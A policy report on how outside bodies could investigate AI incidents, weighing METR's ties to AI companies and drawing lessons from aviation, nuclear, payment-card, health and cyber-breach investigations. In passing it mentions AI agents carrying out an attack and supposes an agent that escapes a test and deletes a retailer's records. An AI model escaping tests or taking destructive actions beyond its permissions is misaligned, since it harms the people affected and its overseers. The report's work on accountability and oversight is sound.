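SE Gyges (2026) argues in the blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because of METR's ties to people at AI companies. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

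SE Gyges also examines METR's funding, which recently included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had paid for. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. SE Gyges suspects that everyone expected Coefficient Giving's money to end up at METR but admits to having no proof.

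The social ties seem a more serious problem than the funding. The $10 million is about a seventh of the commitments METR announced in August, and it came through another organisation. A friendship between an investigator and a manager doesn't appear in financial accounts, but it can affect how hard the investigator presses for a document.

METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which SE Gyges considers a form of payment. The model use at OpenAI was worth less than 1 per cent of what METR raised in six months, so METR could fairly easily have paid for it. It would still have depended on OpenAI for processing speed.

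SE Gyges contrasts METR's roughly 35 employees with the thousands at Anthropic. Six people inside one company is already about a sixth of METR's staff, and the three investigators at OpenAI were short of time. METR is large enough to investigate one incident well, but it is probably too small to monitor several companies continuously and also respond when two of them have incidents in the same month.

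The hardest objection to answer is that the company can remove its investigators. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges replies that those supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can end METR's role whenever it likes. Even an unbiased investigator who hopes to return next year has to consider whether another embarrassing finding would prevent that.

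In its pilot study of agents at four companies, METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships had affected how it designed the process. It had offered the companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without METR telling the public. METR also did not always want to be seen as a watchdog. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight.

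### The attack on links to effective altruism

Other critics object to what the evaluators believe. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to the movement as well as to the companies. Some White House officials and AI executives share the second concern.

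Curi also reports that one of the lead investigators at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, within weeks of the report's publication. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. Nothing suggests that the appointment affected the report. But talks about a board seat can begin long before the announcement, so declarations of interest should also cover positions that investigators or their close relatives are discussing.

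The two criticisms imply opposite mistakes, since an investigator with friends at the company might go easy on it, while one who fears that AI will end humanity might exaggerate what a model did. The same person could do both, by being alarmist about the technology and lenient towards managers they trust. One review proves little, but METR's November review doesn't fit either criticism well, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low and disagreed about the threshold.

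It would be better to add investigators who hold different views on AI risk and let them publish a dissent, as the Forum's second condition implies, than to exclude everyone with strong views. Exclusion would remove many of the people who have the necessary skills, and their replacements would have views of their own.

### METR's disclosures and the case for voluntary access

METR's independence rules deal mainly with funding. It doesn't accept money from AI companies, from employees of frontier developers, or from donors acting at their direction. Its funding comes from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, with some from the UK AI Security Institute and a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. The UK institute's funding would be a conflict of interest if anyone asked METR to investigate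 the institute's own incident with Mythos 5.

These rules do less to address ties that come from friendships and job moves. Curi notes that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models. These people do have the right skills, but a small field also makes it harder to find an investigator with no ties to the company.

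Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, suggests a different safeguard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to form their own views. Outsiders could then tell which evaluators were competent and tough, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Her argument is convincing when the evidence is public, as much of it was in the OpenAI report, but less so when the company has removed most of the best evidence from an assessment.

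The remaining defence, which also applied to the OpenAI report, is that voluntary access is better than none. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but depended entirely on their goodwill. That seems fair. Voluntary access produces information now, and it can lead to better terms later, but only if investigators publish what each company refused.

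### Forensic investigators for payment cards

Merchants that accept payment cards have much less choice about being investigated. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes security rules for businesses that handle card data. The council also keeps a list of approved companies called PCI Forensic Investigators. When thieves steal card data from a merchant, the card brands can require the merchant to hire a company from this list at its own expense. Visa gives the merchant five business days to hire one and won't accept a forensic report from anyone else.

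The merchant picks the firm, but the rules exclude firms with certain earlier business ties to the merchant. A firm that has assessed the merchant's security, advised on it or monitored the merchant's network might have to criticise its own work. The investigators follow a set procedure and fill in a standard report, which goes to both the merchant and the card brands. The council can remove a firm from the list for poor work.

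The card brands impose this system through contracts, so it didn't need a statute. A merchant accepts their rules in its contract with the bank that processes its payments. If it refused an investigation, it could lose the ability to take cards, and few shops could survive without that.

Investigators under the scheme still compete for merchants' business, and a place on the list doesn't guarantee good work. The casino operator Affinity Gaming hired the security firm Trustwave after a card breach in 2013. Another firm, Mandiant, later found that the intruders were still active. Affinity sued Trustwave, alleging that it had examined only a small part of Affinity's systems and wrongly declared the breach contained.

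The card brands also have their own interests, because they can use the report to decide how much money to recover. After a breach at the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa collected about $13 million from the retailer's banks, which passed the cost on to Genesco. Genesco sued, arguing that Visa had no right to the money. Card investigators are therefore more independent of the merchant than of the brands that receive their reports.

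A similar scheme for AI would need an organisation whose refusal to do business with a developer would seriously harm it. Cloud providers could make an approved investigation a condition of renting computing power, but several of the largest have invested in the developers or compete with them. Insurers and government buyers have fewer conflicts of interest, but less control over whether a developer can keep operating.

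METR would also fail the strict form of the rule on earlier ties. It published the results of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and a month later its staff were investigating an attack by agents, some of which ran on that model. Its list of updates shows seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and safeguards in a little over a year. Excluding every organisation with a record like this might leave hardly anyone who understands the models. Until the field grows, a more practical rule would bar anyone who tested the model or safeguard involved and require a lead investigator from another organisation.

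### The nuclear industry's own institute

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of that year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a dues-paying member.

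Roughly every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team of about 20 people to each plant for about two weeks. Some are INPO staff and others are experienced people on loan from other utilities. They watch the operators at work, interview staff and look at how the plant deals with its mistakes. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, and it can't fine a company or shut down a reactor.

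Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why utilities nevertheless take the ratings seriously. Each year INPO's head tells the assembled chief executives how the plants scored, so an executive with a bad plant has to face the others whose businesses it endangers. Their concern is partly financial. If the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance, federal law requires the owners of all US reactors to contribute, up to a current limit of more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

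The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, backs up INPO's peer pressure. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, that pressure got results only after the commission had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to change much. In March 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

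INPO can also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is independent of any single plant but not of the industry, since utility executives dominate its board and its staff on loan return to their employers. Such a body would probably be good at spotting the worst performer but poor at questioning a habit that all its members share. Turning off the filters against hacking during tests was such a habit among AI developers in 2026, and an institute run by them might have considered it normal.

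AI developers also lack most of the pressures that make INPO's ratings effective. They have no mutual insurer and no duty to pay for each other's accidents, and in the United States no regulator licenses their models. Most utilities in 1979 had their own territories and little reason to hide good practice from one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. If developers copied INPO's visits and ratings without these pressures, a company could ignore a bad rating.

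### Scores and remedies

The table gives 2 where the company under investigation has little or no control, 1 where the company or its industry has some, and 0 where the company has most of the control. For ties, 2 means that rules exclude investigators with conflicts of interest, and 0 means that close ties are part of the design. The scores are rough judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a company that can refuse access can make the other safeguards useless.

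| Part | OpenAI investigation | NTSB | Card investigators | Nuclear institute | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0: OpenAI invited them | 2: the law appoints it | 1: merchant picks from an approved list | 2: one institute covers every plant | Random or outside assignment |
| Payment | 1: no fee, but free model use | 2: Congress pays | 0: merchant pays the firm | 1: members' dues | Pooled funding |
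| Scope | 0: OpenAI set the dates and kept training out | 2: NTSB decides | 2: card rules set it | 1: institute decides, under industry executives | Fixed terms, with a right to widen the scope |
| Access | 0: OpenAI could refuse or end it | 2: subpoena power | 1: refusal risks losing card payments | 1: refusal risks losing insurance | Guaranteed minimum access; right to publish refusals |
| Editorial control | 1: investigators wrote it, OpenAI could redact | 2: NTSB writes and publishes | 2: standard report to the card brands, not public | 1: institute decides the rating, not public | Limited grounds and time for redaction |
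| Ties | 1: disclosed, but close | 1: ethics rules for staff, but manufacturers take part | 2: rules exclude earlier business ties | 0: borrowed staff and industry executives | Declarations, cooling-off periods, several investigators |

Good experimental evidence supports changing who selects and pays investigators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), describes a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half of the 473 factories in the trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted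 less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Rechecking findings would also be harder in an AI investigation, because an agent's motives are harder to measure a second time than smoke is.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pool of this kind for AI. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, rotate them, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund. Since the Forum belongs to the developers, it would be safer to give them no say in the choice of assessors. The developers should also commit their contributions several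 years ahead, because otherwise a company could stop paying after a bad report.

Random assignment needs more investigation teams than existed in 2026. Suppose a fund has approved eight teams, but five have recently worked for the company and two are busy with another incident. Only one is left, and a company that tracks which teams are available could guess which one. For now, an outside body could choose the most suitable team and publish its reasons.

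Standard terms of engagement are easier to introduce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends them so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. For incident investigations, the company and the investigators should sign the terms before any incident, when neither knows who will be embarrassed. The terms should guarantee a minimum number of days, let investigators follow the evidence beyond the original dates, and let them return if they find material is missing, a right the investigators at OpenAI lacked.

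Brundage and colleagues also call for assessors to disclose their financial relationships, and for a cooling-off period when people move between companies and auditors in either direction. The right length is hard to choose because the field changes so quickly that someone who has spent two years away from frontier models may no longer understand them. One compromise is to let former employees investigate other companies straight away but keep them off their old employer's cases for two years. They should also sell any shares they hold in a developer before working on its incidents.

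Using several investigators can partly compensate for ties to the company that no rule would catch, provided they come from different circles and reach their conclusions before discussing the case with each other. For example, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both looked into why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, so readers can see that they disagree about the reason. A second team roughly doubles the cost, so a responder might use one only for level 4 incidents and for level 3 incidents where the first team has close ties to the company.

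The easiest and quickest remedy to adopt is a right to publish that a company refused access. Investigators would keep a list of what they asked for, when they asked and what the company answered, and would publish it even if the company ended the investigation early. They might have to describe some items in general terms for security reasons. Amodei has already promised Anthropic's evaluators something close to this. A responder with little other leverage should insist on this right before agreeing to start.

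## Protecting candour while publishing findings

An honest account of an AI incident can help prevent the next one, but it can also harm the company. Hoefer notes that such an account may show what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor could use the same details to argue that the company should have acted sooner. Competitors could learn how it trains its models, and attackers could learn how to repeat a break-in. Staff who expect this will choose their words carefully or say nothing. Aviation, health care and computer security each protect what people say after a failure, but their methods have very different effects on what gets published.

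### NASA's confidential reports

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but the airlines had no system for passing on such warnings.

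The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots had good reason to distrust it, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. Martin, who writes for the pilots' website Boldmethod, notes that several reporting schemes had already failed since the Second World War. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that the agency expected to receive more information if NASA, which does not police pilots, collected the reports and kept everyone involved anonymous. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

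Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details, so that analysts can call with questions. Staff then remove identifying details from the report, detach the strip and return it to the reporter as proof of filing, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System*. *Safety through confidentiality*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that "ZZZ" usually replaces airport names. NASA also destroys the original reports, according to General Aviation News (2019).

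Reporters get limited immunity as well as anonymity. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* cites the rule that the FAA will not use these reports against people. When the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, filed a report within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show a pilot to be unqualified. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

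NASA says its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 1.4 million reports since 1976 and has never revealed a reporter's identity. According to AOPA, it received 94,302 reports in 2017, or more than 1,800 a week. It has issued over 6,000 safety alerts, roughly one for every 230 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert still have some use, because researchers can search them in a public database. About ten part-time experts were reviewing every report within three days when the system's director told InvestigateWest that its funding had not risen since 1997. The number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is, because people choose whether to file and some file mainly to get immunity.

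An outside responder could run a similar channel for staff at AI companies. If it had no power to punish anyone, it would share NASA's main advantage. Anonymity would be harder to provide, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with tens of thousands of airline pilots. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, warns that rare combinations of categories can identify a case even without names. People in the field would recognise a report about agents that met in a package store, even if an analyst removed many of the details. The responder could hold back an unusual report until it has similar ones from other companies, unless the danger is urgent.

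An engineer at an AI company has more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. The responder can't grant immunity from dismissal, but it can ask each company to promise in writing not to punish staff for honest reports.

Reporting can be both mandatory and confidential. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's aviation rules, under which some reports are mandatory and others voluntary, names are removed, and people who make honest mistakes are treated fairly.

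### England's safe space for health investigations

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has investigated risks to patients in England since October 2023. MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* explains that it can require health professionals to cooperate. In return, the law creates a "safe space" for what they say. The *Health and Care Act 2022* forbids HSSIB to disclose protected material to anyone, including information, documents and equipment it holds in connection with an investigation. HSSIB publishes its reports, but MDU Journal's *Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch* notes that courts cannot admit its findings as evidence.

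HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists four exceptions:

- **Safety risks.** HSSIB may disclose material if it reasonably believes this is necessary to address a serious and continuing risk.
- **A High Court order.** The court has to weigh the interests of justice against the danger that people will withhold information from later investigations.
- **The investigation itself.** Under Schedule 14 of the *Health and Care Act 2022*, investigators may share material when their work requires it.
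- **Offences.** HSSIB may disclose material in connection with investigating or prosecuting an offence.

The original bill would also have let senior coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, demand protected material. Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill* records the objection in the House of Lords that a coroner who obtained the material would in practice have to disclose it at the inquest. HSSIB's current list of exceptions does not include coroners. The courts have protected evidence from air accidents just as firmly. After the Shoreham airshow crash of 2015, the High Court refused to let a coroner use protected material even though the public had already seen it at a criminal trial, according to UK Inquest Law Blog's *A coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*.

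Patients object that the secrecy applies to them too. In HJA's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a solicitor describes a client who had asked for documents about her own case shortly before the Act became law. The client had an arguable right to see them until the Act cast what the solicitor calls a "cloak of secrecy" over the investigators' work. Penningtons' *Contrasting the duty of candour and the safe space* contrasts this secrecy with the duty of candour, which requires health providers to be open with patients when care goes wrong. A patient can still ask the hospital for her medical records, but she can't see what a nurse told the investigators, which matters most if the nurse told them something the hospital left out.

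England has used a different arrangement for some maternity cases. Medical Protection's *What does 'safe space' mean for safety investigations in the NHS?* describes about 1,000 investigations a year that had no safe space. Investigators wrote unpublished reports for the hospital trust and the family. The two arrangements suit different needs, since a bereaved family wants to know what happened, while other hospitals need to know what keeps going wrong. An AI responder will usually have to meet both needs after the same incident.

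Staff also have to believe in the protection. The government planned to move HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates and inspects health providers, but dropped the plan in October 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that patient safety managers had worried staff would speak less openly to a combined body, even if the legal protection stayed the same. This is opinion, not a measured effect, but the FAA made the same judgement when it handed its reports to NASA.

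HSSIB's safe space will soon cover evidence about AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* that HSSIB has begun investigating ambient voice technology, software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The safe space protects whatever HSSIB holds, so it presumably also covers documents from the software's makers.

### When lawyers run the investigation

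American companies have no comparable safe space after a cyberattack, so many rely on legal privilege. People who sue a company can normally make it hand over relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with consultants who help the lawyer. A related rule, work-product immunity, protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. After a breach, companies therefore often have a law firm hire and direct the forensic investigators.

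*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how legal privilege affects investigations, using 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes conducted between 2020 and 2022. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), reports that the interviewees included 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders and 16 people from the insurance industry. The researchers reached about 70 per cent of the law firms and 65 per cent of the forensic firms that worked with more than two cyber insurers. They also sent participants a summary of the findings and asked for corrections.

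The later interviews included 23 lawyers who specialise in breaches. None always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than one time in 20, because the report would have to list every mistake. When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it closely. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a server was vulnerable.

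Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator proposes nine improvements and the client makes three, someone harmed later can point to the other six. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. Investigators replied that complicated advice gets lost when staff leave, and that a security team needs something in writing to get funding from its managers. Some lawyers answered that the written advice was often boilerplate meant to sell more services.

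Outsiders also received much less information. Woods and colleagues report that one of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5 per cent of claims. Lawyers usually answered insurers' and auditors' questions by telephone, and one regulator had almost stopped asking for reports. Lawyers were more willing to have a report written when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures tend to be the least documented.

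The lawyers' caution grew after several courts rejected their claims of privilege. In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers. The bank hired a law firm the day after it discovered the breach, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been much different without a lawsuit. The bank had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had shared the report with technical and management staff. Courts had rejected similar claims by the health insurer Premera in 2017 and the dental insurer Dominion in 2019.

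Target did better after its 2013 breach because it ran two investigations. The card brands required one, and Target accepted that plaintiffs could see it. Target's lawyers directed the other, which a court protected from disclosure. None of the people interviewed recommended this as a general strategy.

One lawyer estimated that about three-quarters of his cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that fewer than a quarter do now. Interviews can't establish how common a practice is or whether it makes companies less secure, and participants have an interest in not blaming their own profession. But lawyers, investigators and insurers, who have different interests, all described less writing and less sharing, which makes the main finding fairly convincing.

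An AI company's lawyers will probably want to hire the outside responder themselves. The responder should refuse, because it would then be working for the lawyers and could have trouble insisting on a written report. The company can still pay for a separate, privileged inquiry to prepare its defence.

### What to withhold and who decides

*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail for a public report, for researchers who need to reproduce an incident, and for a court. A responder could sort its material along these lines:

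| Material | Public | Other developers and evaluators | Responder and authorities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events, dates, causes and company decisions | Yes | Yes | – |
| Working attack methods | A general description until there is a fix | Those who need them to protect their systems | Full details |
| Training methods | Only what the conclusions need | Shared with the developer's consent | What investigators saw |
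| Names of staff and private individuals | Job titles and general descriptions | Same as the public | Names |
| Interview notes | Findings drawn from them | Same as the public | Notes, held by the responder |

The public version should be as full as possible, partly because other developers depend on it. Cotra observes that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors privately, so they mostly learn about each other's work from what is public. The methodology appendix to the report on OpenAI did not include the investigators' prompts or code, so another team could follow the reasoning but not repeat the analysis exactly.

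Trade secrets are the hardest category, because almost anything about a model might be one. If investigators publish them freely, companies will share less next time. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that worries about exposing intellectual property have led to under-reporting elsewhere. A company that wants information withheld should still have to say which competitor could use it and how. It could explain that publication would reveal how it generates training tasks, but calling the information "commercially sensitive" should not be enough.

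The company should propose what to remove from the report, the investigators should accept or reject each proposal, and a reviewer should settle disputes. A company that makes the final decision can hide its own mistakes, and investigators who decide alone may publish something dangerous without knowing it. Both sides should choose the reviewer before any incident. The reviewer needs to understand AI security and should have no financial ties to either side. Disputed security details should stay out of the report until the reviewer decides.

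Readers need to know how much text was removed, who asked for the removal and why, and whether the findings depend on it. OpenAI's investigators marked the places where the company had removed text, which is a good start. A better note would read: "About 40 words removed at the developer's request to protect training methods. The finding on motives does not depend on them." If a conclusion does depend on missing evidence, the note should say so, and the reviewer should confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion.

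Marking what was removed from a report doesn't show how a company's comments changed the draft's tone or emphasis. Investigators could publish those comments with the final report, with the same material removed. The company's lawyers might then send fewer comments and object by telephone instead, so investigators should also keep a list of oral requests.

### When to publish and what to tell those affected

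Investigators who rush a report may get it wrong, but if they take too long, other companies may repeat the mistake before it comes out. Wijk and colleagues published four weeks after they reached their agreement with OpenAI, so a first factual report within 30 days is realistic for a serious incident. The explanation can follow within 90 days. If investigators need longer, they should say why and publish what they have.

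Hoefer writes that the false tip to the Philadelphia police involves at least three timelines. A report should give the dates when the event happened, when the company noticed it and when the affected people heard about it, so that readers can see whether a delay came from poor monitoring or from a decision to wait.

After the immediate warning and before publishing its report, the responder should tell the people whose systems or data an agent touched what the agent did to them, what it took and what remains unknown. They should also be able to read the passages about themselves before publication, correct factual errors and choose whether the report names them. They shouldn't be able to veto a finding, because a victim may want to hide its own poor security.

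The English objections also suggest that affected people should have a right to the logs and transcripts that concern them, with other people's data removed, even when interview notes stay closed. The developer should provide the logs and transcripts because it holds the originals. People whose private records were in a stolen database may never hear from its owner, so the responder should check that the owner has told them.

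### Comparing three levels of legal protection

Safe harbours can protect security researchers or AI developers. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, describes safe harbours for researchers who find a weakness and report it responsibly. Safe harbours for developers are more controversial because they may protect the company that caused the harm. Brundage and colleagues describe a conditional version for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. These companies could receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in some serious or bad-faith cases. GovAI's proposal to trial safe harbours is also meant to encourage early candour.

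Suppose an agent escapes from a test and deletes a small retailer's stock records, and the retailer loses $2 million.

| | Full safe harbour | Protection for the report alone | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the retailer sue? | No, if the developer met the conditions | Yes | Yes |
| What evidence can it use? | None, because it has no claim | Logs, transcripts and company messages, but not the investigators' conclusions | All of these and the report |
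| What will the developer's staff tell investigators? | Probably the most | More than without protection, if they trust it | Probably the least |
| Main danger | Careless developers leave victims to pay | Victims need their own experts to prove the cause | Companies avoid written findings |

Critics object that protecting those who report incidents shields negligence, and they are largely right about a full safe harbour. NASA's reporting system can be generous to pilots partly because a careless pilot may die in the crash. An AI developer doesn't share the retailer's loss in that way, and may save money by taking risks with other people's systems. Employees who speak honestly should therefore receive leniency before their company does. Even the pilots' immunity doesn't cover accidents, and the violation stays on record.

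Protecting only the report is a better compromise if the facts can still be used in court. It would resemble the rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions, but not its factual reports, out of damages suits. Investigators could report an embarrassing cause or make an expensive recommendation without giving a plaintiff a ready-made argument. The retailer could still prove negligence from the developer's records, but it might struggle to pay for an expert, so the investigators should publish a separate factual record that it can use in court.

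Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for cyberattacks. A new privilege would cover a company's response to a breach, but not its security work beforehand. The company would keep the privilege even if it shared the material with insurers or regulators. In return, it would have to disclose specific forensic evidence. The researchers also suggest barring plaintiffs from using a company's later repairs as proof of earlier fault, as US courts already do for physical safety measures.

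Laws that protect reports must also require disclosure. Otherwise, a company could move its most damaging material into the protected file. The protection should end if anyone lies to investigators, destroys evidence or hides a continuing danger.

Fear of being sued probably makes companies careful, although Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies showing that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. The fear seems to affect what companies write down in far more cases than reach a court.

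A private responder can't create these protections by contract, because a contract doesn't bind a prosecutor or an outsider who sues. Until a law provides them, interviewers should tell staff that a court might order the responder to hand over its notes. The responder can limit this risk by deleting notes on a fixed schedule, but it must keep any that are relevant to a lawsuit it expects.

### Model publication terms

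A responder could put these terms in its standing contract with each developer. None of them requires a new law.

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| The developer hires the responder directly, not through a law firm, and the responder always writes a report. | The worst incidents would otherwise be the likeliest to go unrecorded. |
| The responder controls the text. The developer may request removals only to protect personal data, a victim's identity, security or a specific trade secret. | Embarrassment and legal risk are not grounds for a removal. |
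| The developer has ten working days to correct facts and request removals in writing. After that, the responder may publish. | The developer can't delay a report by failing to answer. |
| A reviewer chosen before any incident settles disputed removals within five working days. | Neither side can look for a friendly reviewer once it knows what is at stake. |
| Each removal carries a note of its length, the reason, who asked for it and whether a conclusion depends on it. | Readers can judge how much the missing text matters. |
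| The responder publishes the developer's comments on the draft, with the same removals. | Readers can see attempts to change the tone or emphasis. |
| A factual report appears within 30 days of the responder's first access and a full report within 90. If either is late, the responder publishes the reason and a new date. | Other developers may be running the same kind of test. |
| Affected people see the passages about them five working days before publication and can get the evidence that concerns them. | They can correct mistakes, prepare for publicity and pursue a claim. |
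| Interview notes stay confidential unless a court orders disclosure or the responder finds a crime or a serious continuing danger. Interviewers explain this first. | Staff know what the promise covers before they speak. |
| The developer won't punish staff for honest answers. This doesn't protect deliberate harm, lying or destroying evidence. | Employees usually have more to lose than the company when they admit a mistake. |
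| The factual record is separate from the analysis, and the developer won't claim privilege over it. | Victims can use the facts, and a future law could protect the analysis alone. |
| The terms are public from the start and still apply if the developer ends the investigation early. | The developer can't bury a finding by ending the contract. |

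## Choosing a legal form, powers and funding

A standing contract binds only the developers that choose to sign it. The founders of an outside responder therefore have to decide early where its authority will come from. Companies might invite it in, as OpenAI invited METR, or the industry might run it. Governments can license private firms to do the work, fund a centre without giving it powers, or create a board by statute.

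### Five forms compared

| Form | Authority | Access | Money | Speed | Reach across borders | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited non-profit | The company's consent | What the company agrees to | Donations and grants | Days or weeks; hours if its staff already work inside | Anywhere a company agrees | It goes easy on a company so that it can come back |
| Industry body | Membership rules | Members' files, as far as the rules go | Members' dues | Fast among members | As wide as the membership | It overlooks bad habits that all members share |
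| Panel of approved firms | A licence, or the rules of a powerful customer | Fixed in advance by the licence or rules | Usually fees from the company under investigation | Fast, if a team is free | Firms can travel, but the licence may have no force abroad | Firms compete to be lenient |
| Publicly funded coordination centre | Reputation and the ability to publish | What people choose to send | A government grant | Hours for a warning | Good where other countries have similar centres | Companies ignore it, or the government cuts the grant |
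| Statutory board | A law | Subpoenas and a right of entry | Money voted by the legislature | Months or years to set up, then days | Depends on help from other governments | Politicians remove its members or leave seats empty |

A non-profit that works by invitation is the easiest form to start, since it needs only staff, donors and one willing company. Contracts with several developers would make the non-profit harder to intimidate, because it could lose one client and still continue its work.

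An industry body can make all its members open their files under the same rules, but only if leaving would have serious consequences for them. Nuclear operators would lose their insurance if they left their institute, whereas an AI developer that left a similar body in 2026 would have faced only some bad press.

A panel of private firms could probably supply the most investigators soonest. Some American states have begun to move in this direction. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Illinois requires third-party audits of frontier developers, unlike California and New York, and that Virginia has a law on independent verifiers that imposes no requirements. In a paper on an early draft of a federal bill, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private verifiers are more agile than a regulator and can use the same technology as the developers.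 That is plausible for hiring and tools, but a developer that chooses its own verifier can quickly switch to a more lenient one, so somebody else should assign the cases.

A coordination centre is well suited to issuing warnings and tracing unknown agents. It is poorly placed to find causes, because companies are least likely to send it the documents that would reveal them. It can still be a sensible first step for a government. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, proposed that Britain's technology ministry build a small capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database.

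Only a statutory board can get documents from a company that doesn't want to hand them over. Its power to demand records and question witnesses would be as useful with next year's models as with this year's, so the usual objection, that legislatures are slow, applies less to it than to detailed technical rules. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a House hearing on 2 December 2026, the Republican Eric Burlison asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then. This is a good objection to detailed technical rules.

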